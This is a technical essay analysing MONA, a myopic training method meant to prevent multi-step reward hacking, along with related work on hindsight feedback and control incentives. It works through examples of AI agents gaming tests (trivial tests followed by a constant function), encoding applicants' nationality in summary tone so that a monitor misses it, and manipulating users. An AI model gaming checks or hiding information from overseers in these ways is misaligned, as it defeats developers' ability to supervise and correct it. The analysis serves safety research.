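$$\begin{aligned} v_m(s) &= r^I(s,m(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_m(s')] \\ &\geq r^I(s,m(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_\pi(s')] = Q_\pi(s,m(s)) \\ &\geq Q_\pi(s,\pi(s)) = v_\pi(s). \end{aligned}$$

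The first inequality uses the assumption about the next state. The second holds because $m$ picks the action with the highest $Q_\pi$, which is at least the value of the expert's action.

Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA with imitation. An agent that copies the expert perfectly only matches the expert, while MONA does better by looking one step ahead. But the improvement is in measured return, so it can consist of a hack even if the expert has never cheated.

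In the coding example, suppose the expert is an honest programmer who gets 0.8 for writing thorough tests and 0.6 for writing honest code, a total of 1.4. To score trivial tests, the overseer needs to know what reward the honest programmer would get after them. Suppose honest code loses 0.1 for its length and passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, so it gets 0.6 after thorough tests and 0.9 after trivial ones. If we count the score for the tests as part of the measured reward and add the later reward to it, the options are as follows.

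| Later reward included in the approval | Thorough tests | Trivial tests | Agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | Thorough tests |
| What honest code would earn | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | Trivial tests |
| What the highest-scoring code would earn | 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 | 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 | Trivial tests |

When the honest programmer's returns are used as approval, the agent writes trivial tests and then writes a constant function to get the immediate reward. Its measured return is 1.7, above the expert's 1.4, as the theorem implies.

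Approval based on an expert's returns blocks some hacks that an agent would learn from ideal approval. Suppose the agent could spend step 1 hiding a switch in the scoring program, and would earn a huge reward if it flipped the switch in step 2. An honest expert would never flip it, so hiding the switch adds nothing to the expert's return and earns no approval. Trivial tests would still earn approval, because they raise the score of whatever code comes next, including honest code. Approval from an honest expert therefore removes the incentive for preparations that need a dishonest follow-up, but not for those that raise the return even when the later steps are honest.

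### Approval from a frozen decision-maker

Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of approval in a variant of their loan experiment. In the main version, another language model scores the summary of the application, and MONA doesn't learn to use nationality. In the variant, a frozen model, which training doesn't change, used each summary to make the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Running a policy forward to see what reward it gets is called a roll-out.

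Farquhar and colleagues note that this idea is conceptually related to decoupled approval. The frozen model never learns from the agent, so the two can't develop a private code together. The hack still came back, because the agent learned to express nationality through the sentiment of its summaries and the frozen model responded to that sentiment. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in an application, the loan decisions changed too.

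This result closely fits Theorem C.4, although the paper does not connect the two. The expert is the frozen policy, and the approval of a summary is the return that this policy gets from it. A decision that agrees with the biased data earns 1 and one that disagrees earns −1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen model agrees with the data 65% of the time after neutral summaries and 85% of the time after summaries that are warm about applicants of one nationality and cool about the other. Neutral summaries then have an average approval of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 and slanted ones 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so the MONA agent improves on the expert by slanting its summaries.

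This can work even if the frozen model has no information about nationality. The model only has to approve loans slightly less often when the summary is negative, as a good loan officer would. The theorem guarantees only that the agent won't do worse than the expert, so it doesn't prove that the hack had to appear. There also had to be a way of writing that made the frozen model's decisions score higher, and the agent had to learn it in training. Farquhar and colleagues report that it did so quickly.

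In the earlier comparison with a frozen, untrained decision-maker, the ordinary agent switched late in training to a way of conveying nationality that it could read better itself but that the frozen decision-maker read less well. This suggests that approval from a frozen roll-out would prevent such a switch, because it rewards only hints that the frozen model already responds to. In this task, though, those hints were enough for the hack to return.

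### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. These methods differ in who would complete the task after the agent's action and in how the approval gets the result.

| Construction | Who completes the task | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's own plan | Overseer | Overseer's prediction |
| Value of the action | Agent | Overseer's prediction |
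| More powerful predictor | Overseer or agent | Prediction by a market or research team |
| Simulation with the overseer's policy | Overseer | Simulator or real environment |
| Simulation with the agent's policy | Agent | Simulator |
| Recreated reinforcement learning | Agent | Real environment |

An overseer who works from their own plan imagines finishing the task themselves after the agent's action and approves if the action would help. The agent then has no reason to prepare anything that only a cleverer agent could use. But the overseer must know how to complete the task, so they won't approve a useful first move in a plan they couldn't carry out.

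Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, since judging a plan is easier than making and executing one. They expect that the overseer will often be right to predict an action's value by assuming the agent will continue, without seeing what it does next. For example, an engineer could approve a colleague's request for measurements that only the colleague knows how to analyze. The main experiments used this kind of approval, which still requires the overseer to see why the action helps.

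The overseer can also delegate the prediction to somebody better at it, such as a research team. This allows the agent to learn strategies whose value the overseer alone would not see. It also creates a principal-agent problem, because the delegate knows more than the overseer and may not act in the overseer's interest. MONA makes the agent's plans understandable to the delegate, but the delegate may not explain them to the overseer.

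In the next construction, the overseer completes the task instead of predicting, either in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and the reward they get is used as the approval. This rules out hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. But the overseer may complete a hack without realizing it, and the agent then gains by nudging them towards it. Farquhar and colleagues cite the frozen roll-out as an example of this failure, with the frozen model in the overseer's place.

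If the agent's own policy completes the task in the simulator, the agent can coordinate with itself again. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator offers some protection, because the agent gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator lacks. For example, if a simulated office has no staff to bribe, the approval can't reward preparations for bribery. Farquhar and colleagues observe that a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

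In the most extreme case, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real environment, looks at the final reward, and calculates the same credit that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would.

The order of the list depends on what the overseer predicts as well as how they predict it. In Farquhar and colleagues' description, an overseer who has their own plan judges progress towards the goal. In the coding example, such an overseer prefers thorough tests because they would reveal mistakes in the code. If the overseer instead predicted the score their honest code would get, they would give trivial tests 1.6 and thorough ones 1.4. They would then teach the hack even while using the safest construction on the list, which has no simulator and no observed outcome. Instructions to overseers must therefore specify judging progress towards the goal rather than estimating the reward.

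There is little evidence about the order itself beyond the frozen roll-out. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a small pilot that used approval from learned classifiers but did not test the constructions that use simulated outcomes.

### Prediction markets as overseers

A prediction market lets people trade on a future event, so that the price reflects their combined forecast. Farquhar and colleagues include markets among the high-effort ways of producing approval, along with tournaments and entire research projects, because none of these needs the actual outcome of the agent's action. They also allow markets in the post. But in the paper, they also use markets as their example of delegation going wrong.

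Suppose the loan agent writes a summary whose tone hints at nationality, and traders bet on the reward that the decision will earn. A trader who notices the hint can profit by buying, which raises the price, but earns nothing by telling the overseer why the price is high. The overseer then gives the summary high approval, rewarding a hack that the trader understood. A research team has a better chance of avoiding this because the overseer can ask it for a written explanation as well as a number.

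Changing the question the traders bet on would help only partly. They could bet on whether a panel would consider the decision fair after a long investigation. They would then have a reason to mark down a slanted summary, but only if they expected the panel to detect the slant.

To be accurate, a market has to pay traders according to what eventually happened, so the successful ones learn from the outcomes of earlier episodes. The price for the present action is fixed before its own outcome, so the diagram for this episode has no arrow from later states to the approval, and the theorem holds. But the price is then an estimate of future reward that improves with experience, which reinforcement learning researchers call a critic. Many ordinary algorithms score an action by adding its reward to the critic's estimate for the next state. One could describe such an algorithm as MONA with a well-informed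 market as the overseer, and it would learn multi-step hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

The rule against approval reverse-engineered from outcomes therefore has to cover outcomes from other episodes, which is more than the theorem requires. A rule that strict would also exclude a market whose traders had learned from enough earlier episodes, although the post explicitly permits markets.

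### Letting the overseer see what happened

A serious argument for using outcomes anyway is that an agent can mislead an overseer who has to score an action before its consequences appear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot. The chatbot knows the features of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them. Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation and $U(s,z)$ the benefit they eventually get if the true state of the world is $s$. Feedback given at once reflects the shopper's expectation, and hindsight feedback reflects what a model of the world predicts:

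$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\left[U(s,z)\right].$$

Here $b$ is the shopper's belief about the world and $P^W$ is the world model's. The chatbot can raise the first quantity by changing the shopper's belief, for instance by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. It can't raise the second quantity this way if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, because the conversation then affects that quantity only through what the shopper buys.

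Liang and colleagues trained language models both ways, with a larger model playing the shopper and simulating outcomes. They scored the shopper's benefit as −1 if the purchase failed the shopper's requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and otherwise by how close the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. With immediate feedback, one model reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' average benefit fell to −0.71. With hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes.

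Two hundred people then used two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Right after the conversation, participants rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback dropped to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The average benefit was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight, and the rates of regret were 0.64 and 0.23. An overseer who judges immediately can evidently be very wrong about a single conversation, and MONA does not correct that error.

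Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback improves as evaluators see further ahead. If an evaluator sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the difference in return on which they base a comparison is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The theorem assumes, however, that evaluators compare what they see by the true reward, with some random error. MONA is for cases where this assumption fails.

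Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy, which is a single-step hack, and that using outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks, as in the frozen roll-out. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to give feedback in advance and address single-step hacks by other means, such as AI assistance for overseers.

Whether hindsight helps depends largely on what it reveals. In the database example, a simulation that includes a failed recovery from the old backups would show what the agent left out. In the coding task, an evaluator who sees only that the function passed all its tests would reward trivial tests, but seeing the function fail on an ordinary list would prevent this. A shopper can easily check whether a television has the right resolution. For the loan decisions, the evaluator can check only whether they agree with the biased data, and an evaluator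 who relies on that check will reward the use of nationality.

Because the world model is independent, the agent can't change its mistakes, but it can still benefit from them. If the model always assumes that deliveries arrive on time, a chatbot loses nothing by recommending a seller who never delivers. The shopping experiments largely avoid this problem because a table of product features determines whether a purchase meets the requirement. Their consultations are also short and end in one decision, which leaves little room for the long preparations that MONA is meant to discourage.

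## Can a multi-step hack appear when nothing rewards it?

A multi-step hack can appear even if neither the overseer nor the training algorithm gives any credit for what comes later. According to the theorem, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states, so it has no incentive to avoid a hack either. It won't choose a lower-scoring action to set up a hack, but it will carry one out if the highest-scoring action at each step happens to lead there.

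Farquhar and colleagues also describe the agent as indifferent to its future self's results. They conclude that it won't choose an undetectable hack even if it knows how to carry one out. This follows if the hack's first step lowers the agent's immediate reward, but otherwise an indifferent agent has no reason to refrain from that step.

### When both choices score the same

Suppose the overseer in the coding example gives trivial tests 0.8, the same as thorough ones. The best code still earns 0.75 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the two steps total 1.55 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, only the 0.8 counts in step 1, so the two kinds of test tie. An agent that always writes thorough tests in step 1 maximizes the MONA objective, but so does one that always writes trivial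 tests and then a constant function.

The model's habits from before training then decide what it does. We can calculate their effect if training includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model, as RLHF does. The best policy under that penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{trivial})}{\pi(\text{thorough})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{trivial})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{thorough})}\; e^{(r_{\text{trivial}} - r_{\text{thorough}})/\beta}.$$

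With equal rewards the exponential is 1, so the ratio doesn't change. A model that wrote trivial tests for 20% of problems before training will still do so afterwards, and it will have learned to exploit them in step 2. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share of trivial tests falls to about 3% if thorough tests earn 0.1 more reward, and rises to 65% if trivial tests earn 0.1 more.

In the real experiment, the grading model's slight preference for comprehensive tests probably prevented a tie. Before telling Filan about this preference, Lindner had suggested that the agent had an inductive bias (a tendency that doesn't come from the reward) against trivial tests, and that nothing in training would push it away from its usual tests. Filan wasn't sure, because trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. The team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

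The grader's instructions don't mention coverage. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average, which the instructions describe as representing the tests' "overall quality and effectiveness". That phrase may have encouraged the preference, but a grader who followed the point system exactly would give ten trivial tests full marks.

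Such a grader might even give thorough tests a lower reward, because the model is more likely to make mistakes on awkward inputs. If the model gets the expected output wrong for one awkward input in twenty, thorough tests average 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.965, while trivial tests average 1. Rewarding only correctness can therefore slightly favour trivial tests, and MONA would then teach the model the hack even though nobody had looked ahead to step 2.

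Lindner pointed out that both methods used the same grader, but only ordinary reinforcement learning led to the hack. This is good evidence that myopic training caused the difference between the two agents. It doesn't show that MONA would have avoided the hack with a grader that had no preference for comprehensive tests. Filan said that if people rewarded preparations for a hack as much as normal work, he would have to care a great deal about what a model was likely to try first. Lindner expected real overseers to score good work somewhat higher, even if their scores were noisy.

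For the MONA objective to rule out a two-step hack, the set-up must therefore earn strictly less in its own step than some alternative:

$$r^I(s,a_{\text{set-up}}) + r^A(s,a_{\text{set-up}}) < \max_a\left(r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right).$$

An optimal agent never completes a longer hack if even one necessary step falls short in this way. The theorem doesn't establish the inequality, which depends on the scores in each task.

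### What habits did in the loan experiment

Ties are common when an overseer checks for only one fault. In the loan experiment, the monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality and judged little else, so most summaries that didn't mention it scored about the same. Filan wondered why the MONA agent didn't reveal nationality by accident. A model that reads that an applicant is Welsh might associate the applicant with dragons, a Welsh emblem, and leave a trace of that in the summary. MONA would then reward the agent for using the trace in step 2, when it makes the loan decision.

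Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or that the model was not good enough at decoding, and said that stronger training might still produce the hack. He also noted that an agent is much more likely to accidentally leak a single bit than a complex message.

The same lack of incentive applies to useful preparation. Nothing in step 1 rewarded the agent for including the facts it would need for the decision, yet it decided about as well as possible without using nationality. Lindner attributed this to the short applications and the lack of a length limit, which let the model repeat everything that seemed relevant. He said the team was surprised that this worked and would have added approval for complete summaries if it hadn't.

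Habits can persist even when the reward opposes them. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention it and still encoded it in the summary. They think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality before training. Such a habit helps when it happens to match what the designer wants, but it doesn't come from MONA.

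### A set-up that pays off by chance

In an appendix titled "No Guarantees", Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can produce multi-step hacks even with perfect optimization. A set-up may earn a high immediate reward for reasons unrelated to the hack. The agent then finds the set-up "by accident" and only has to learn to exploit it in a later step.

In the coding example, suppose the overseer likes tests that are easy to read and gives trivial ones 0.85. The MONA agent writes trivial tests because 0.85 is more than 0.8, then writes a constant function because that earns 1.0. Its measured return is 1.85, and it behaves the same as an ordinary agent that learned to write trivial tests to get the second reward. The overseer didn't predict anything about the code, and the later state didn't affect the approval.

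Lengthening the horizon has no consistent effect on such accidents. In the three-step problem with returns of 91 and −91, an agent with a horizon of one takes the path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, while an agent with a horizon of two takes the other path. These are measured returns, so the reward of 100 could come from a hack. The agent with a horizon of one would then reach the hack because the first reward happens to be positive, and a developer who shortened the horizon from two steps to one to make the agent safer would introduce the hack. As a rule of thumb, Farquhar and colleagues still expect longer horizons to bring both more capability and more potential for multi-step hacks.

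Lindner told Filan that the team had looked for assumptions that would support a stronger theorem, but found no set they were happy with. One option was to assume that a random policy is very unlikely to run into a hack. Filan suggested assuming that each reward is usually close to the one before it, so that what happens next year is a better guide to the distant future than what happens tomorrow.

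We can check what Filan's assumption implies for two paths of three steps. Let the difference between their first rewards be a normal random number with mean zero, and let each later difference equal the previous one plus an independent number from the same distribution. The sum over the first step has a correlation of $3/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.80$ with the full sum, and the sum over the first two steps has a correlation of $8/\sqrt{70} \approx 0.96$. Two such sums with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability

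$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

An agent with a horizon of one therefore picks the path with the higher return about 80% of the time. The figure rises to 91% for a horizon of two and 100% for a horizon of three, so longer horizons increase the return on average.

However, the same assumption makes accidental hacks more likely. If early rewards predict later ones, a hack with a high reward at the end will usually have a well-rewarded first step, and the agent with a horizon of one will take it. A safety argument works only if hacks are an exception, with set-up steps that score badly even though the later rewards are high. This would be true if set-ups look odd to the overseer, as Lindner expects, but the short horizon doesn't guarantee that they will.

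### When unmotivated influence is harmful

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to open the box is enough to keep it shut.

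They also compare stability with a safeguard that makes a user type out a command before deleting a code repository. This prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete the repository. A password would protect against both accidental and deliberate deletion. Removing incentives works best where accidents are unlikely but deliberate interference is easy.

A single example of ordinary behaviour that does harm shows that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a system is stable. They note that several earlier methods for removing incentives implicitly depended on stability. MONA depends on it too, and more broadly than a method that protects one variable. MONA removes the incentive to control anything after the present step, so all later states need to be safe from side effects of whatever earns approval now.

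The 2022 paper tests path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, and the system turns out to be unstable. Neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users return more often if they click, and they become more interested in the topics they see. The networks learn from the clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst.

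By default, this selection favours networks whose users have developed predictable tastes. Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive by calculating the selection score as if the network had not influenced the users' preferences. They tried three ways of estimating those uninfluenced preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it.

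Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users always came to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations caused faster drift, because an accurate network shows a user the same topic more often, so part of the harm came from doing the task well. A MONA agent that made one recommendation per step would have the same problem. It would have no incentive to change users' tastes, but it would still change them by showing users what they were most likely to click.

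Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content that most interests someone with a particular world-view also happens to radicalize them. A recommender could then systematically radicalize users even if it were optimized only to interest them.

### Influence that looks deliberate

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that a system can learn to act as if it were manipulating a variable it has no incentive to control. They criticize the idea, shared by Carey and colleagues, of rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

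One example is a mobile game that sells weapons and chooses an opponent for each new player. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may overrate the weapon and buy it. To remove the incentive to cause this, the developer makes the game predict purchases as if the loss had not changed how the player ranks the weapons.

The method works when the player is choosing between two equally good swords, one of them flashy and expensive. The player learns the same skills from either opponent, so with the original ranking the system predicts that they will buy the cheaper sword. The system then has no reason to prefer the opponent with the expensive sword.

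Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who faces one overrates it and starts learning to use it. The ranking and the skill change together in every match, so the system's data don't show which one leads to the purchase. If the system has learned to predict purchases from skill, it will still predict a mace sale after the original ranking is restored, and still choose the opponent who carries one.

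In the comments, someone who co-wrote the criticized paper agreed that an agent with no control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect. A later version of the paper uses the term "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. The reply was that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

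MONA removes credit for all later variables together, so it wouldn't remove credit for the ranking while leaving it for the player's later skill. But something the overseer likes now can still be closely related to a later exploit. If the tests an overseer finds clear are usually also easy to pass, training will consistently produce easy tests. The agent will look like it is preparing to write a constant function, although none of its reward for the tests comes from the code.

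Another commenter's example shows how much can depend on the immediate scores. A system suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as they decline one. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post. If they click that first panda post, their opinion of pandas changes and they click all the later ones. On average, five cat posts earn about 0.97 clicks and five panda posts earn 2.

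A system that counts only the next click suggests cats and doesn't change the user's opinion of pandas. If the probability of a click on the first panda post were 55%, the same system would suggest pandas, and the user's opinion would change just as it would with a system optimized to change it.

### Are accidental hacks less dangerous?

Farquhar and colleagues claim that finding a hack by accident is "significantly less dangerous" than explicitly optimizing for one. They argue that long-term hacks are hard to find in the real world, and that a myopic agent is very unlikely to find and exploit one without explicit planning. They don't measure how often such accidental hacks happen.

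Suppose a hack needs four set-up steps, and each has a one in ten chance of being the highest-scoring option. If the chances are independent, all four steps score highest in only one case in 10,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need this coincidence, because a large enough final reward can make up for low scores along the way. But the chances may not be independent, because an overseer who likes anything that makes the next step simpler might approve of all four.

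The ice-cream example from the 2022 paper also suggests that accidental harm is rarer than deliberate harm. The ordinary agent pushes the person into the river in every episode, while the path-specific agent does so only when it happens to act at random. Farquhar and colleagues calculate what each agent would score if a push subtracted 11 points. The path-specific agent's average falls from 1.43 to 0.9, which implies about one push in every twenty episodes. An accidental push is as bad for the person as a deliberate one, so the lower frequency is less reassuring when a single accident could do irreversible harm.

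Lindner told Filan that random errors in approval are fairly harmless, because dangerous hacks tend to be subtle and hard to reach by random exploration. He worried more about systematic errors that happen to reward setting up a hack. He didn't expect these to be common, partly because he hoped people would correct their biases once someone pointed them out, but he considered the question open.

The claim seems most convincing for hacks with elaborate or peculiar set-ups, such as blocking a camera with a box to hide the agent collecting a second reward. It is less convincing when the set-up is an easy way of doing ordinary work. For example, trivial tests take less effort than thorough ones and are more likely to be correct, so an overseer could easily reward them unintentionally. Developers can also make accidental hacks more common by training several models and keeping the one with the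 highest measured return, since that may well be a model that learned a hack by chance.

A developer who knows of a hack can check the danger directly by asking overseers to score its set-up alongside honest alternatives. MONA is mainly for hacks nobody has thought of, where the developer doesn't know which set-ups to test.

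## Does gradient training follow the objective that the theorem assumes?

The MONA theorem describes an agent that picks the best action at every step. A real agent is a neural network that starts out imperfect and changes gradually during training. The same parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) produce the action at every step, so an update that improves one step can alter the others. Developers also usually train several versions and keep one. Each of these facts could let later rewards influence the agent's earlier actions.

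### Two updates that differ by one term

Let $r_i$ be the whole score for step $i$, $r^I + r^A$, and let $\theta$ be the network's parameters. The exact gradient of the expected total score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\,\sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_i$ more likely. The inner sum determines how far to move. It leaves out rewards from before step $i$, because the action can't affect them.

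The MONA update keeps only the first reward in the inner sum:

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\; r_i\Big].$$

The two differ by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\,\sum_{j>i} r_j\Big],$$

which credits each action with the rewards of later steps. A developer who scores every step separately, adds up the scores and follows the exact gradient of the total is therefore doing ordinary reinforcement learning, however carefully the overseer chose the scores. Myopia has to come from how the algorithm assigns credit.

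In the coding example, let $p$ be the probability that the agent writes trivial tests, and let $p$ be a sigmoid function of a single parameter. Each update to that parameter is $p(1-p)$ times the credit for trivial tests minus the credit for thorough tests. If the agent already writes the highest-scoring code in step 2, ordinary training gives trivial tests a credit of 1.7 and thorough tests 1.55, so at $p = 0.5$ the update is 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ +0.04. MONA gives them credits of 0.7 and 0.8, so the update is 0.25 × (−0.1) ≈ −0.03.

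Ordinary training can favour trivial tests even if the agent doesn't know how to cheat. In the earlier example, honest code earned 0.9 after trivial tests and 0.6 after thorough ones, so an agent that still writes honest code gets a total reward of 1.6 with trivial tests and 1.4 with thorough ones. It therefore learns to write trivial tests first, and may learn to write the constant function later.

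The omitted term can also be written in terms of the states that the agent visits. Let $d_i(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $i$, and $R(s)$ its average score there. The expected total is the sum of $d_i(s)R(s)$ over all steps and states, and the product rule splits its gradient into two parts:

$$\sum_{i,s} d_i(s)\,\nabla_\theta R(s) \;+\; \sum_{i,s} R(s)\,\nabla_\theta d_i(s).$$

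The MONA update keeps only the left-hand part, which improves the agent's scores in the states it visits. It drops the right-hand part, which gives the agent credit for visiting different states. This omission in the training algorithm corresponds to the missing path in the theorem's diagram.

### What this requires in code

Farquhar and colleagues implemented the cut in two ways. In their gridworld, where a table can hold a value for every state, they used value iteration, which starts by setting every value to zero. Each pass then updates a state's value to the highest sum of present score and expected next-state value that any action there offers. The number of passes is the optimization horizon $M$. With $M = 1$, the next state's value is still zero, so the agent maximizes only the present score.

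For neural networks, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) splits recorded episodes into single steps, so the code that computes the update can stay the same. But this works only if the code treats the end of each step as the end of an episode.

Many algorithms use a critic's estimate $V$ of future reward and judge an action by

$$r_i + \gamma V(s_{i+1}) - V(s_i).$$

Using $\gamma V(s_{i+1})$, the algorithm's own estimate of future rewards, in place of the rewards themselves is called bootstrapping. If the software treats a cut as an interruption rather than an ending, it may add this term back. A critic trained the same way will then learn the value of the rest of the episode, even though no training example is longer than one step. In the coding example, the critic would learn that trivial tests lead to a state worth 1.0, and the algorithm would again credit them with 1.7.

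Subtracting $V(s_i)$ makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, because $V(s_i)$ doesn't depend on the action. Farquhar and colleagues used such a value estimator in their language model experiments, with a learning rate ten times that of the policy. Even a critic that predicts the distant future leaves the average unchanged, as long as the algorithm only subtracts its estimate for the present state and doesn't add its estimate for the next one.

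Heath also cut recorded episodes into short ones in his version of the gridworld. He left the discount factor at 1.0, which has no effect with a horizon of one because there are no later rewards to discount. His code includes a check that each reward stays attached to the right step. If the rewards shifted by one position, the tests would receive the code's score, which is 1.0 for trivial tests and 0.75 for thorough ones, and training would directly reward the hack.

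Some training methods for language models apply a single score for the whole episode to every token. These need a larger change because they have no separate score for each step. A developer can check any method by changing the reward in the last step of a recorded episode and recomputing the credit for the first step, which should stay the same under MONA.

### Is the myopic update the gradient of anything?

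MONA is equivalent to discounting with $\gamma = 0$, but its update is not the gradient of the discounted return with that value. The true gradient of a discounted return also multiplies the update for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, counting from $t = 0$. With $\gamma = 0$, this factor is 1 in the first step and 0 in all the others, so the true gradient would improve only the first action.

Most practical algorithms leave the factor out. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined eight algorithms from a popular software library and found that all of them omit it, though only one of the eight accompanying papers points this out. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the resulting update for the gradient of the discounted objective. The omission is useful for MONA because, without the factor, setting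 $\gamma = 0$ trains every step on its own score.

Nota and Thomas prove, however, that for every discount factor below 1 there are tasks in which the shortened formula is not the gradient of any function. Their example has two states. In the first, the agent either continues to the second or ends the episode, and earns nothing in either case. In the second, one of its two actions earns 1. Let $\sigma(\theta_1)$ be the probability of continuing and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ the probability of the rewarded action, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function. With $\gamma = 0$ the update is

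$$g_1 = 0, \qquad g_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

$g_1$ and $g_2$ are not the partial derivatives of any smooth function. If they were, $g_2$ would change with $\theta_1$ at the same rate as $g_1$ changes with $\theta_2$. But $g_2$ changes with $\theta_1$ at the rate $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive, while $g_1$ does not change with $\theta_2$.

No such function exists. If it did, raising $\theta_1$ would leave its value unchanged, because $g_1$ is zero. Raising $\theta_2$ would then increase the value by a large amount. Lowering $\theta_1$ would again leave it unchanged, and lowering $\theta_2$ would now decrease it by much less than it had increased. The parameters would be back where they started but the function's value would be higher, which is impossible because a function has only one value at each point.

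This does no harm by itself. When every state has its own parameters, as in the example, the update for a state is the gradient of the average score there, multiplied by how often the agent visits it. Small enough updates therefore improve the average score in every state the agent visits, as the MONA objective requires, though more slowly in states it rarely visits.

If we hold the recorded states in a batch of training data fixed, the update is also the exact gradient of an objective, the average score over those states. After the update the agent visits different states, so the next batch has a different objective, and no single function is the objective for every batch. Nota and Thomas note that their theorem doesn't rule out gradients of such fixed-batch objectives, including the one used by PPO. The neural-network version of the gridworld experiment used PPO.

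### When the steps share parameters

Another of Nota and Thomas's examples is more troubling. It has three steps, with $\gamma = 0$, and two actions, which I'll call A and B. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing A in every state.

| Step | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 if the agent chose A in step 2 | −100 if the agent chose B in step 2 |

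Step 1 pushes the parameter towards A with strength $2p(1-p)$, and step 2 pushes it towards B with strength $4p(1-p)$. The reward in step 3 doesn't depend on what the agent does there, so that step has no effect. The agent ends up always choosing B, which gives the worst possible reward in step 1 and the worst possible total, −99.

Short-sightedness alone would cause most of that loss. With separate parameters and no approval, the agent would choose A and then B, for a total of −97, but it would still choose the action with the highest reward in step 1, as the theorem assumes. With a shared parameter, it gives up reward in step 1 because the same parameter value earns more in step 2.

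Approval can change the result. If an overseer gives A a bonus of $b$ in step 2 because of what follows, the combined push towards A is $(b-2)p(1-p)$, so a bonus above 2 makes the agent always choose A. With separate parameters, the bonus would have to exceed 4 before the agent chose A in step 2. Sharing parameters can therefore help or hurt.

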